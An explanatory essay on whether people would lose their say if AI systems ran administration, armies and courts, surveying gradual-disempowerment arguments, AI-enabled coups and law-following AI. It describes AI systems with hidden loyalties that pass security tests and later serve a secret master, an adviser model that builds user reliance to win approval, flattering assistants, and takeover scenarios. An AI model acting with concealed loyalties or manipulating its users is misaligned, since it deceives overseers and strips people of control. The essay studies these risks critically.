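# Would Humans Be Sidelined if Machines Governed, Commanded Armies and Judged Disputes?

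## What the scenario says and what counts as being sidelined

Government by machines is a hypothetical arrangement in which AI systems and robots run public administration, command armed forces, decide legal disputes and develop their own successors. An AI system is software that produces judgements, plans or actions. A robot is a machine through which such software acts physically. People who discuss the idea often say "robots" for both, which is a little misleading, because software with no body would do most of the governing and nearly all of the judging. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how likely this arrangement is and what would happen to people under it. Some of the more pessimistic answers are that people might be sidelined, even if nobody died or went hungry. They would still be present, perhaps prosperous, and formally in charge, but unable to change what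 the institutions do.

### Four jobs

Governing is mostly administration. A parliament passes a limited number of laws in a year, while agencies make millions of decisions about tax, benefits, licences and visas. A machine government would have to make those decisions as well as draft the laws. Command of armed forces runs from picking a target to deciding whether to fight at all. Policing is hard to separate from it because, as Idle Words' *Who Will Command The Robot Armies?* points out, technologies that armies develop for distant wars tend to leak back into civilian life. Judging covers everything from a parking fine to a murder trial, plus the appeals. Developing better machines differs from the other jobs in that it is not a branch of the state. But whoever controls it decides what future machine administrators, commanders and judges will be like, so a mistake there carries over into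 the other jobs.

One reason to expect a country to go this far comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 interview with two economists, Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago and Philip Trammell of Stanford and the research group Epoch. Imas pointed out that licensing and liability rules keep people in some jobs for reasons unrelated to how well they do them. A law firm's client, for instance, wants someone who will stand behind the work. Trammell replied that such frictions looked "transitional" to him, including the custom of trusting only humans to legislate, judge and sit on juries. Politics has changed form many times, from hunter-gatherer bands to empires, and he expects an AI-run political system to out-compete the alternatives once it is much more efficient than they are.

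This is an argument from selection. Machine government would spread even if nobody liked it, as long as countries with it outgrew or outfought countries without it. But the argument depends heavily on the word "efficient". An efficient army wins wars, while it is much less clear what an efficient court is, or why a country with quick judgments would beat a country with slow ones.

### Advice, delegation and decisions that nobody supervises

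People can hand work to a machine to different degrees, as a single claim for disability benefit can illustrate. A man with a damaged spine fills in the claim form, attaches a letter from his doctor and waits for a decision.

If the AI system only advises, it processes the file and recommends a decision, such as refusal because the medical evidence is thin. A caseworker also reads the file, and she decides. Delegation means handing over a decision while keeping a usable power to change it or take it back. In this case, the system issues the refusal itself, and no official sees the letter before it goes out. But the department wrote the criteria, its staff check a sample of refusals every month, the man can get a person to reopen his case, and the minister can withdraw the system.

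In the unsupervised version, the man gets the same refusal letter, but nobody checks samples of the decisions. A second AI system hears his appeal, other software adjusts the criteria to hit a spending target, and the officials who used to know how to assess a bad back have retired. He finds out whether people supervise the system only when he tries to get the decision changed.

Engineers and soldiers say a human is in the loop if a person must approve each decision, on the loop if a person may intervene while the system acts, and out of the loop if no person takes part in the individual decision. These terms describe one decision at a time, so they don't reliably show who is in control. In the delegated version of the claim, the department is still in charge even though every human is out of the loop. A caseworker who must click "approve" on every file, at forty seconds a file, is in the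 loop but may control nothing. Licensing rules of the sort Imas described could keep her in that job for decades.

### Why a good income does not settle the matter

Much of the writing on automation treats it as a question about money. *Who owns the robots rules the world*, a typical example, argues that workers without ownership stakes will become serfs of the people who own the machines, so workers should own capital themselves rather than rely on governments to redistribute income.

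Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, examine ownership in a far more extreme economy. They define full automation as a state in which it is technologically feasible to automate the production of every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and in which capital, meaning everything productive besides labour, is abundant. Labour is then no longer necessary for producing the things people value, though people may still work, and their wages may even be very high.

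Both conditions concern production, not who writes the law or sends troops abroad. A fully automated economy could still have an elected parliament, and a country could in principle hand its courts to machines while half the population still worked in jobs such as cutting hair and driving lorries. Trammell and Patel also separate production from politics. In a footnote, they picture an economy in which the state owns all the capital. Private individuals would, they hope, receive cash from time to time. They would choose what to consume and make political decisions, but would have no part in decisions about production. Under machine government, private individuals would not make the political decisions either.

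Suppose a woman lives on a generous dividend from a public fund, has a good flat and travels when she likes. Her country goes to war, and nobody she could have voted for took part in the decision. One system fines her and another rejects her appeal. This is relative disempowerment, in which people live well but lose their say. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms.

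A purely economic measure would miss her problem until somebody stopped the dividend. Imas told Patel that if people depend on a cheque, it matters a great deal who is in power, and he called such an arrangement "really dangerous". *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, says more bluntly that once people have no leverage, meaning nothing that the state or its rulers need from them, their income is charity. It adds that this charity would cost very little because the economy would be so rich. The woman's comfort is therefore believable, but it depends on someone else's goodwill. Trammell and Patel themselves allow that a state with an obedient robotic military could put down a revolt far more easily, since it would need no popular support.

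Imas would look more favorably on giving people shares, because shareholders have property rights and do not depend on an official's decision. Those rights offer some protection against a government that wants to cut the payments, but they may not give people a say in how they are governed. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares a humanity living off its capital with the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, a small class that owned almost all the capital, lived on rents and controlled politics. With industrialization, wealth and eventually political power moved to the middle class. The comparison is good evidence that owning nearly everything at the start does not guarantee keeping control. It is weaker evidence about how the losers fare, since the aristocrats lost out to other humans and mostly ended up as citizens with the same rights as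 everyone else.

### Four tests of human agency

Human agency is the practical ability of people, alone or together, to set aims, overrule decisions, win appeals and take back delegated power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) holds that people need a practical ability, working through institutions, to shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI activity. This does not require them to supervise every action or understand every component of a system. The paper writes agency at time t as a quantity H(t) between 0, for none, and 1, for strong influence. It notes that this is not a calibrated scale and does not specify how influence is spread among people or which decisions anyone can contest.

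Four questions are more use than a number when one is looking at an actual institution:

1. Who sets the aims?
2. Who can overrule a decision in time?
3. Who can appeal to someone able to change it?
4. Who can take the power back?

"In time" matters because an order to cancel a missile strike is useless after the missile lands, and a benefit paid three months late may come after the recipient has been evicted. "Able to change it" rules out a helpline whose staff can only repeat the reasons for a refusal. Taking power back requires a legal right to do so, people who still know how to do the work, and a system that someone can switch off without stopping pension payments.

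Each question begins with "who" because the answer needs to specify which humans. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, notes that a cruel dictator losing control of society differs from the loss of democratic human control. Most of the dictator's subjects would have failed all four tests before machines took over. A fair comparison therefore has to start from the say people have now. A single voter in a large democracy has only a small say, which matters mainly because voters can act together.

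Permanence is a further matter. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the agency people have at a given moment from the probability that they will keep it or regain it, and they observe that a low value of either does not prove an irreversible loss. They count permanent disempowerment as one of three existential outcomes, alongside extinction and irreversible collapse. Writing E for any of the three and C for a civilisation-scale catastrophe, they split the total probability in two:

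P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

The last term includes a slow loss of human agency in which shops stay full and trains keep running. Anyone who estimates the risk from AI by adding up possible disasters is assuming that this term is zero.

An independent central bank is a good case for the tests because it is a large delegation of power that doesn't involve AI. Parliament put the Bank of England in charge of interest rates with a 1998 Act. A committee of nine unelected people can make mortgages more expensive across the country. But the government sets the committee's inflation target. The Treasury also has a reserve power to give the Bank directions in extreme economic circumstances, and with eight scheduled rate decisions a year, it has time to use that power. Borrowers who think the rate is too high cannot appeal and have only a political remedy, so the arrangement does badly on the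 third test. Parliament can also repeal the Act. The arrangement is imperfect, but it would be strange to say that the Bank has sidelined the British public.

The euro area is a harder case. The European Central Bank chooses its own numerical inflation target, within a treaty mandate for price stability, and every member state must agree to amend the treaty. The job is much the same, but the public has less control over the bank's aims and would find it much harder to take the power back.

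So delegation alone does not disempower anyone. As Sienicki and Sienicki also state, people may keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions capable of revising the arrangement. Replacement options seem the most fragile of these where AI is concerned. If Parliament took back monetary policy tomorrow, the Treasury could hire economists to run it. But a ministry that has trained no benefit assessors for twenty years would have no one to take over from an AI, even though it had the same legal right to do so. Speed is also a problem, because an air-defence system may have to act within seconds, whereas an interest rate normally stands for weeks before the next decision.

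### Late 2026, and four views of what comes next

In late 2026, people use machines extensively for assistance and delegate some work to them. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, report that American insurers use algorithms to review, approve and deny care, including for people on the public Medicare programme. Judges in Colombia and the United States have consulted AI while deciding cases. In 2023, Brazilian lawmakers passed a law written entirely by AI, and a fifth of state-level legislative staff in the United States reported using it. Physical robots are spreading quickly from a narrower base. According to Mulgan (2026), in *Robots are questions as well as answers*, more than four million work in industry, China accounts for over half of new installations, and some direct traffic on Chinese streets. News reports in August described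 robots performing surgery and running obstacle courses. Mulgan still sees a "gaping gap" between promise and achievement, and Sienicki and Sienicki, writing in October 2026, caution that many catastrophic scenarios depend on capabilities nobody has yet demonstrated. Schneier and Sanders concluded that officials already govern with AI and that AI will not fully govern anyone soon. That judgement dates from December 2025, a long time ago in this field, though it concerns institutions as much as software.

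There are roughly four views on the rest. The position paper *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes the fear that people would lose influence gradually, without anyone seizing power. Others worry more about particular people gaining power. Carvao (2025), for example, imagines a 2028 in which a handful of oligarchs with exclusive control of the most advanced systems bypass legislatures. Schneier and Sanders hold that the same tools can spread power or concentrate it, depending on who uses them, which leaves room for people to delegate a good deal and stay in charge. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (2014) defends automating war and even the making, administration and enforcement of law, partly on the grounds that designers can build machines without human biases and failings. If he is right, perhaps people should give up some of the control they stand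 to lose.

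## The case that people would lose influence without anyone seizing power

Six researchers, most of whom work on AI safety, have made the fullest argument that people would lose influence gradually. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its institutions even if no AI system ever rebelled and nobody staged a coup. The conference version is a position paper titled *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. The argument covers the economy, culture and states, but the part about states matters most here.

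### The premises

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for the degree to which a system, whether a government or software, satisfies what people want. They assume that today's large institutions are fairly well aligned in this sense, though they don't claim that governments are just, and they stress that nothing guarantees even the present level. The forum essay *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that the argument needs institutions responsive enough for people to correct them, so anyone who overestimates today's alignment has to re-examine the rest of the argument. That seems right for anyone designing remedies, but the argument itself can start from a fairly low level of alignment, since people only need some influence to lose.

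The next premise is that alignment has two sources. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate efforts to steer an institution, such as voting, while implicit alignment comes from the institution's need for human work and thought. If a government doubles a property tax and most of the country thinks the increase is theft, voters can remove the government at the next election. But long before then, assessors may work slowly, police may avoid enforcing the tax, and so many owners may refuse to pay that collection costs more than it brings in. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this second kind of protection because nobody has ever seen a state without it.

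The argument depends mostly on the claim that both kinds of alignment weaken as institutions come to need people less. For implicit alignment this is almost true by definition. It is less obvious for voting, which is a legal right that doesn't depend on having a job. Kulveit and colleagues answer that elections could continue but have less effect on what governments do. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the current law is. A government that needed little from its citizens would also have less to lose by cutting back their rights. Pensioners don't fit this view easily, because most of them no longer work and many democracies still treat them rather well. One could reply that pensioners have children and former colleagues whose work the state needs, but it's hard to tell how much of their influence comes from that and how much from voting.

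AI systems may also follow bad incentives more effectively than people do. A benefits office with a target for closing cases already has a reason to refuse claims. A caseworker sometimes bends the rules for a claimant, but software built to hit the target might never do that. Problems in one institution can then spread to others, as when rich companies buy political influence. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the worst case to keep themselves alive.

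### Taxes, force and law

Most governments rely heavily on their citizens for tax revenue. Kulveit and colleagues note that pay for labour in the United States has stayed at around 60% of GDP for more than a century. This reliance gives governments a financial reason to keep people healthy, educated and inventive. If AI systems did most of the work, profits from AI would replace wages as the main source of tax revenue. Governments would lose that reason, and citizens would lose whatever bargaining power it gives them. Kulveit and colleagues see an existing example in rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue.

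The new revenue might not be so generous. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models European welfare states and finds that automation shifts income towards capital, which they tax more lightly than labour. Tax receipts rise, but by less than output. A government in this model gets no windfall comparable to oil revenue. It has expensive public services to fund, a good reason to automate its own staff, and a continuing need for the remaining wage-earners. Another position paper, *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), urges governments to tax AI use before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Such a tax might well fill the budget gap, but it would also make the state depend on AI for revenue, which is the condition that Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

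Force is the second thing that people supply. Soldiers, police officers and intelligence staff keep a government in power, but they also restrain it. Individuals or whole units can refuse orders, and if the government badly harms the population they come from, they may overthrow it or let others do so. Surveillance software and autonomous weapons would take over much of their work, and these machines have no ties to the population that might lead them to refuse an order. The public would also lose protest as a last resort, because a state that can predict unrest could break up protests while they were still small.

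The influence people would lose through the automation of armies looks like the most serious of the losses. A government that no longer needs its people's taxes has less reason to care about them, but a ruler who fears his own army still has to keep a lot of people content. Automating the army removes that need too. It is hard to do unnoticed, though, because someone has to order the weapons and disband the regiments.

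Legislators write the law, judges interpret it, and officials apply it with some discretion, which allows sensible exceptions to rigid rules. AI systems could do all of this instead, and people would then lose that discretion. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would also stop being able to understand the law, because machines might write rules that suit other machines. This fear is probably the weakest part of their account. Many people already can't handle a planning appeal without a lawyer, and software that explains the rules in plain language might leave them better off. The loss of discretion is more worrying. An AI judge could make exceptions too, but only of the kinds its operators allow, and a government could narrow those for every court in the country at once.

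### Why governments would do it anyway

Kulveit and colleagues name three incentives for states to adopt AI, including geopolitical competition and administrative efficiency. The point about competition is close to Trammell's argument that AI-run political systems would out-compete the rest, but Kulveit and colleagues add that the advantages of moving first, for example in military uses, encourage states to hurry. AI could make administration more efficient because software works around the clock, applies a policy consistently and may cost less than officials in the long run.

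The remaining incentive, greater control, differs from the others. AI officials, provided that somebody really controls them, don't build their own power bases, take bribes or defy orders out of conviction. Some of these behaviours protect citizens by restraining the ruler, who sees them as defects. A ruler who automates to eliminate them is removing that restraint on purpose, which comes close to a deliberate seizure of power even if no single purchase amounts to one.

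But people could lose influence without such a ruler. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how the first adopters of AI do well. Politicians with AI advisers win elections, so their rivals get AI advisers too. Later, a company's board may overrule its AI and see the share price collapse because the AI had the better strategy, and officials may not understand a system well enough to change what it does. Kulveit and colleagues think relative disempowerment could even look like good government, with less crime, less petty corruption and quicker services.

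Earlier writers had described parts of this process. Paul Christiano's essay "What Failure Looks Like" (2019) described a society that gets better at improving whatever it can measure, such as the rate of reported crime, while people lose the ability to steer it towards what they actually care about. Andrew Critch later imagined companies automating their management one after another until they formed a network of production that no human could stop. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario in which unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons in 2030 and overtake humans at almost every remaining job. The robots eventually outnumber humans among voters, and humans lose political power through ordinary elections.

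Kulveit dislikes the comparison with Christiano. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, he complains that even very smart readers avoid the argument by treating it as some story they already know. The two arguments do differ, at least in emphasis. Christiano's society goes wrong because its machines pursue poor substitutes for what people want. Kulveit and colleagues add that even if machines carried out their instructions perfectly well, people could still lose out because the institutions giving those instructions no longer needed people.

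### Does it still happen if AI does as it is told?

Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups could use AI to seize power, doubts that last step. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes that he calls very rough, he argues that the convincing versions of the story either involve misaligned AI or end with a few humans holding most of the power. If people stop earning wages, income goes to the human owners of capital. He also can't see how the heads of the leading states and AI companies would lose control of systems that obey them. These leaders, perhaps dozens of people, would have truthful and extremely capable assistants to warn them that they were about to lose everything through their rivalry, and they would have strong selfish reasons to listen. Davidson guesses that an outcome where alignment is technically solved but all humans still lose power is about ten times less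 likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

The figure is a guess, as Davidson says. He objects to the mechanism as an account of how humanity as a whole would lose control, but he finds it much more convincing as an account of how most people could lose their power while a few owners and officials kept theirs. A citizen who can't appeal against a fine or vote against a war is about as badly off whether or not a few people keep power. The objection matters for the claim about humanity as a whole, and for deciding whom to worry about.

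Kulveit's reply, which he also calls very rough, first considers two meanings of "aligned". If it means that AI does what humanity would want after careful reflection, he agrees the problem goes away. If it means that AI does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants tolerably well, he thinks his argument still holds. He then asks whom a government's AI would serve. It might serve the state as an institution, in which case no human has real power and officials rubber-stamp its decisions. Or it might serve particular people, such as the American president, which would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship.

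Kulveit uses the British tax authority as an example of formal power remaining after real power has gone. It still collects revenue in the name of the King, who has almost no say in how much it takes or where the money goes. A commenter pointed out that the monarchy did not lose this power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The example shows that a title can long outlast the power it once carried, but it's poor evidence that people lose power without a fight.

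Davidson asked in return why the people in office wouldn't see the danger coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI aligned to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, including protecting its people. These are good questions. Kulveit's choice between an impersonal state and a dictator also leaves out how a decent civil service works now. Civil servants work for elected ministers within the law, and judges decide what the law requires when a minister's orders conflict with it. AI systems could perhaps work the same way, as long as the ministers and judges were people who understood what they were deciding.

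Two other replies do not depend on institutions having a will of their own. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a century of wealth and power after which their AI does as it pleases. The same co-author expects safe systems to perform worse than reckless ones, so competitors would use the reckless ones even if somebody had solved alignment. Duvenaud, another co-author, concedes that aligning AI with its designers' intentions might be enough, but he doubts that people could avoid races to the bottom, because competition goes on at so many levels.

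They also disagree about whether owning capital would protect people. Davidson suggests that the state could use AI taxes to give everyone capital, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns, so that the economy would keep serving people without new redistribution every year. Kulveit answers that the state has to enforce both taxation and property rights, so the plan would make people depend more on an institution that may stop serving them. A co-author points out that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. This is a strong argument against relying on share ownership alone.

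### Whether to worry now

Davidson also thinks it could be a grave mistake to keep decisions away from aligned AI, since people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. He compares human decision-making in a world of far more capable machines to letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions. On his view, handing over a decision can increase people's control, because they are more likely to get what they wanted. This makes sense for someone choosing a surgeon, but less so when the question is what people should want, or when they change their minds and nobody will act on the new instruction.

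He also thinks society can deal with the problem as it appears. A coup or an AI takeover may leave no time to respond, so people need to work on it in advance. A gradual loss would give them years to study it, with powerful AI to help. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it assumes the symptoms will appear while people can still act on them. Kulveit and colleagues instead expect growth and good services to hide the loss while officials and voters lose the means to reverse it.

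Davidson tried to build the strongest case against his own view. He imagined around twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. People come to think it's fine for AI systems to spend resources on their own projects, and they prefer assistants that flatter them to ones that tell them what is happening. Elites fail to coordinate because they distrust each other and their own lives remain comfortable. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but he still thought such large cultural changes unlikely.

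### An AI representative for everyone

Much of the dispute is about whether AI advice would help people keep their influence. Davidson suggests that many problems of oversight would go away if everyone had an AI that actively represented their political interests. Others who share his view argue that people, including shareholders and ministers, would ask such systems how a proposed reform would affect them, and would reject any arrangement that left them powerless. On this account, they would not need a broad agreement, because each person's wish to keep what they have would be enough.

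Kulveit thinks AI representatives would help a little, and he and his co-authors recommend developing them. But he objects that states and corporations would have AI systems too. As an illustration, he supposes that individuals now hold 60% of the world's agency, and that corporations and states hold 20% each. If only individuals got AI representatives, their share would rise, but nobody has explained why companies and governments would go without them. If everyone gets them, those who spend more on computing get better ones.

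A large company can already afford better lawyers than a person suing it, but both sides' lawyers have human brains, so the person's can sometimes outsmart the company's. Kulveit would not expect a cheap model to outsmart an expensive one running at full power. A company can also build its systems to share information and work towards one goal, while the AIs representing millions of citizens would pursue different goals. One proposal is for the government to give every citizen an equally powerful AI and have the AIs debate like an enormous parliament. This would deal with the inequality in computing power, but it relies on a government that already wants its citizens to have a say.

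Even honest advice may not help much. Kulveit imagines an assistant that confirms to its user that people are losing control and that only a massive reform of government would help, then politely declines to help with anything that might destabilise the state. A president who gets such a warning can change the system, while an ordinary citizen can only try to persuade other people. AI representatives would therefore protect leaders better than everyone else, which fits Davidson's expectation that a few people would keep their power.

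Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives a formal reason for caution about an adviser that can only talk. He writes reliance as a number ε between 0 and 1, the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. It changes from one round to the next:

ε(t+1) = (1 − δ) ε(t) + η (1 − ε(t))

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η is how strongly the adviser's messages build it up. With made-up values of 0.05 for δ and 0.2 for η, someone who starts out fully independent follows the advice 20% of the time after one round and 35% after two, levelling off at 80%.

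Oberman proves that relying more on an adviser never increases what a person can guarantee for herself regardless of the advice, and may reduce it. The proof assumes that the adviser can recommend anything she could have done anyway. An adviser rewarded for approval in each exchange also has a reason to build up reliance if the relationship lasts long enough. In one worked example, the adviser's best strategy includes building reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but not fifteen. Wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive, but it doesn't restore what the person has already lost. The model allows for the worst an adviser could do, so it gives little reason to avoid relying on a loyal one. It also leaves out people who learn from the advice and then make their own plans.

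### Definitions, facts and the replies of 2026

Some of this disagreement is about what counts as control, which no experiment will settle. Davidson mostly asks whether decisions are good for people and match what they would have wanted, while Kulveit asks whether people could change those decisions. Sienicki and Sienicki also observe that a loss of agency need not be irreversible, so the word "permanent" needs care.

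Other premises are empirical. It is uncertain whether AI systems will replace people across most of government, and whether countries that keep people in charge will lose out to competitors. The most important unknown is how far states behave well because they need their people, and how far because of elections, courts and habit. If they behave well mainly because of elections, the argument is much weaker. Researchers are a long way from measuring any of this. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that even for armed forces alone, the field still needs a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment.

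People may lose influence even if AI doesn't fully replace them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, considers teams of humans and AI whose output no longer reflects the values that people working alone would have expressed. If such teams are more efficient, they could still get the work. Important work would then gradually move away from human values, even though people still had the jobs.

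Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulates a different loop. Institutions focus on visible crises and bypass human deliberation as slow and expensive. Officials then get less practice, which makes it more reasonable to bypass them the next time. Within 15 to 20 simulated years, human capacity falls too low to recover. Procedures for contesting decisions, combined with rules that reserve attention for serious but less visible problems, delay this to between 25 and 35 years. These figures come from the model, not from data on real institutions. The mechanism is still plausible, and a ministry could check for it by testing whether its staff can still decide a case unaided.

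Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues on sociological grounds that writers on gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as onlookers. Workers have resisted machines before, as when English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812 and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers threatened today are often skilled professionals who may find it easier to organise. He also expects countries to diverge because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions, which makes a uniform global outcome less likely.

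The criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss how states, markets and culture might check one another and explain why they expect those checks to fail. But Jedlička is right that they say too little about open conflict. A law against replacing judges, or a strike by tax inspectors, could stop the sequence early. Jedlička's own examples of resistance are mixed evidence, since he accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The Hollywood writers who struck over AI in 2023 were in a better position because the studios still needed scripts. The timing of resistance may therefore matter more than its size, since a strike puts little pressure on an employer or state that no longer needs the strikers' work.

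## The case that a few people would use machines to shut out the rest

Davidson doubts that humanity as a whole would lose control of obedient machines, but he is much more worried that a few people would use them to take control from everyone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, explain how this might happen. An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by a person or small group who use AI in place of the people whose cooperation a coup once required. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that this could happen even in an established democracy, where successful coups have been very rare.

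### Why plotters have needed accomplices

A colonel who wants to overthrow a government can't do it alone. Officers have to pass on his orders, soldiers have to occupy the ministries, and afterwards somebody has to run the customs service and pay the pensions. Any of these people can refuse, stall or warn the government, and the plot gets harder to hide as it grows. A few battalions may be enough if the rest of the army stays in barracks to see who wins, but plotters have still needed some people to act and many others to go along. Either group could refuse, as French conscripts in Algeria did when generals rebelled there in 1961.

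*Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which the AI company Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave, calls these people the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have traditionally required. AI could make them unnecessary by doing their work. The essay *Liberty by Design* adds that employees who carry out an illegal instruction can still tell the public afterwards, but a fully automated institution would have no employees to do so.

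Kulveit and colleagues describe much the same restraint on governments, but they expect automation to weaken it as a side effect. Davidson and his co-authors worry about someone who notices that it has weakened, or who weakens it on purpose.

### Loyal staff, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

The most straightforward danger *AI-Enabled Coups* describes is that a leader could replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to him. Suppose a finance minister wants the tax authority to go after the opposition's donors. She now needs inspectors to open investigations and lawyers to approve them, and any of these people might refuse or call a journalist. AI systems loyal only to her would open the investigations without objecting. Similarly, a president who had lost an election could order automated military units to hold the capital without needing any officer to agree.

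Such a workforce might look normal beforehand, because loyalty to the minister and loyalty to the law produce the same behaviour as long as the minister obeys the law. Soldiers are harder to replace than tax inspectors, for whom software may be enough. To replace soldiers, a president needs machines that can hold streets and buildings, and any remaining human soldiers could resist those machines. Partial automation would still help the president, who would need fewer willing soldiers.

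An AI system with a hidden loyalty covertly advances the interests of a particular person or group while it appears to work normally. The beneficiary need not hold any office, and might be an executive at the company that built the system. In a ministry, the system could favour certain contractors slightly too often, and an official who read any single file would see nothing odd. In an army, robots could pass their security tests, serve for years and then follow somebody else's orders in a crisis. Davidson and his co-authors also point out that AI systems that help to develop their successors could pass on a hidden loyalty, so a ministry might buy a later system that served someone it had never heard of.

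A small group could also gain power by having much stronger AI than everyone else, even if nobody had tampered with it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies govern the AI they use internally, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next system and, without proper oversight, eventually start using it for their own ends. A minister's office with that advantage could draft a complicated bill and answer every objection before a parliamentary committee had worked out what the bill did. A military command could develop weapons that no other branch of the state understood well enough to restrain.

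Exclusive access seems less dangerous without loyal systems, since somebody still has to carry out even a brilliant plan. But the same executive could use his lead to put hidden loyalties into software that ministries and armies later buy.

Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this sort, so the evidence is mostly about motives. In *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI In Government*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) openly criticize the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk unofficially led in the second Trump administration. They argue that Musk's vision of AI in government had more to do with consolidating power than with benefiting the public. DOGE planned to use an AI tool to help eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules, and for months it was unclear who was in charge. Yet it produced few successful examples of automation and saved little money. If Sanders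 and Schneier are right about the motives, DOGE shows that people near the top of a government may want to replace officials with machines for political reasons, but not that the machines can do the work.

### Carvalho's account of ownership

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) raises a similar worry that doesn't involve a coup. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, begins with a television cartoon in which a superintelligent yogurt bargains its way to supreme executive power over the United States. He suggests that the yogurt could represent the human elite that AI brings to power, though most viewers would take it to be AI itself. He thinks it matters who controls the people who control the AI.

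In Carvalho's scenario, governments that badly want economic growth and fear falling behind their rivals give AI companies separate, more favourable rules. This helps the companies absorb much of the world's energy, logistics and other industries. Security concerns then turn them into partners of the state. Eventually the companies could cut off a country or a disfavoured firm from software it can't do without. Carvalho compares this to a national strike, except that a few owners would be calling it.

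Owners and workers would stop depending on each other. Carvalho argues that advanced economies built welfare states after industrialisation to prevent revolution. Elites who needed neither workers nor a large population to defend the country would have reason to undo reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a universal basic income. He also expects people to put less effort into learning skills once they have to compete with AI, so output could fall instead of growing rapidly. Most people in this scenario are poor and insecure as well as powerless, which makes it a case of absolute disempowerment. Carvalho calls it a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome.

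The argument about concentrated ownership depends on whether the leading companies can keep competitors out, as Carvalho acknowledges. His own timeline of AI has a Chinese model matching leading American ones in 2024, which suggests a lead can be short. The argument about elites and workers doesn't rely on a lasting lead, but it explains little about how the elites' motive would lead to the result. An owner who would gain from closing state schools would still have to get the policy through a legislature, unless elections had already stopped affecting policy.

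Carvalho wants competition authorities to focus on limiting the accumulation of economic control instead of on consumer welfare, and he wants advanced countries outside the United States to develop their own AI. He also proposes choosing some legislators and minor officials by lot. This would make it harder to buy a legislature in advance, but it would do little against someone who commanded an automated army.

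### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

If the danger is that machines obey too well, one answer is to build machines that sometimes refuse. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes roles such as government should be loyal to the people they serve only within the law. The paper defines an AI agent as a system that can do any task at a computer as well as a human expert. Under this proposal, the finance minister's system would refuse to investigate donors without legal grounds, and the president's units would refuse to hold the capital for him after his term ended.

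*Law-Following AI* contrasts AI agents designed to obey the law with "AI henchmen", which break it for their principal whenever the benefits outweigh the risks. A henchman may look law-abiding much of the time, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. People obey the law partly because they fear punishment and partly because they respect it, but a henchman has only the practical reasons. The risk of being sued might restrain a company that used henchmen, but the paper notes that immunity rules often protect governments and their officials. For government work, it therefore favours checking agents before they are deployed. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, likewise want officials to verify that agents will obey the law even when told to break it.

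Older proposals of this kind required programmers to translate laws into computer code, which works badly for rules about what is "reasonable". Current AI systems can read and reason about ordinary legal texts with some reliability, so that obstacle is now smaller. But O'Keefe and his co-authors are unsure which laws an agent should have to follow. They give priority to the core of constitutional, criminal and basic tort law, and would let agents take some legal risks. More than forty scholars discussed the idea in August 2025, and LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not attempt to report a consensus.

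The proposal is weakest where the law is in dispute. If two people both claim to have won an election, an automated brigade has to act on somebody's orders before a court has ruled. A ruler who controls the legislature can also change the law to permit his orders before he gives them. Anthropic tries to deal with this by asking Claude to consider what checks and balances are for, such as stopping people from entrenching themselves in power, even where the law no longer requires those checks. It also asks Claude to refuse to help with an illegitimate concentration of power, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The legal commentary *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* finds this encouragement of conscientious objection the most striking part of Anthropic's document.

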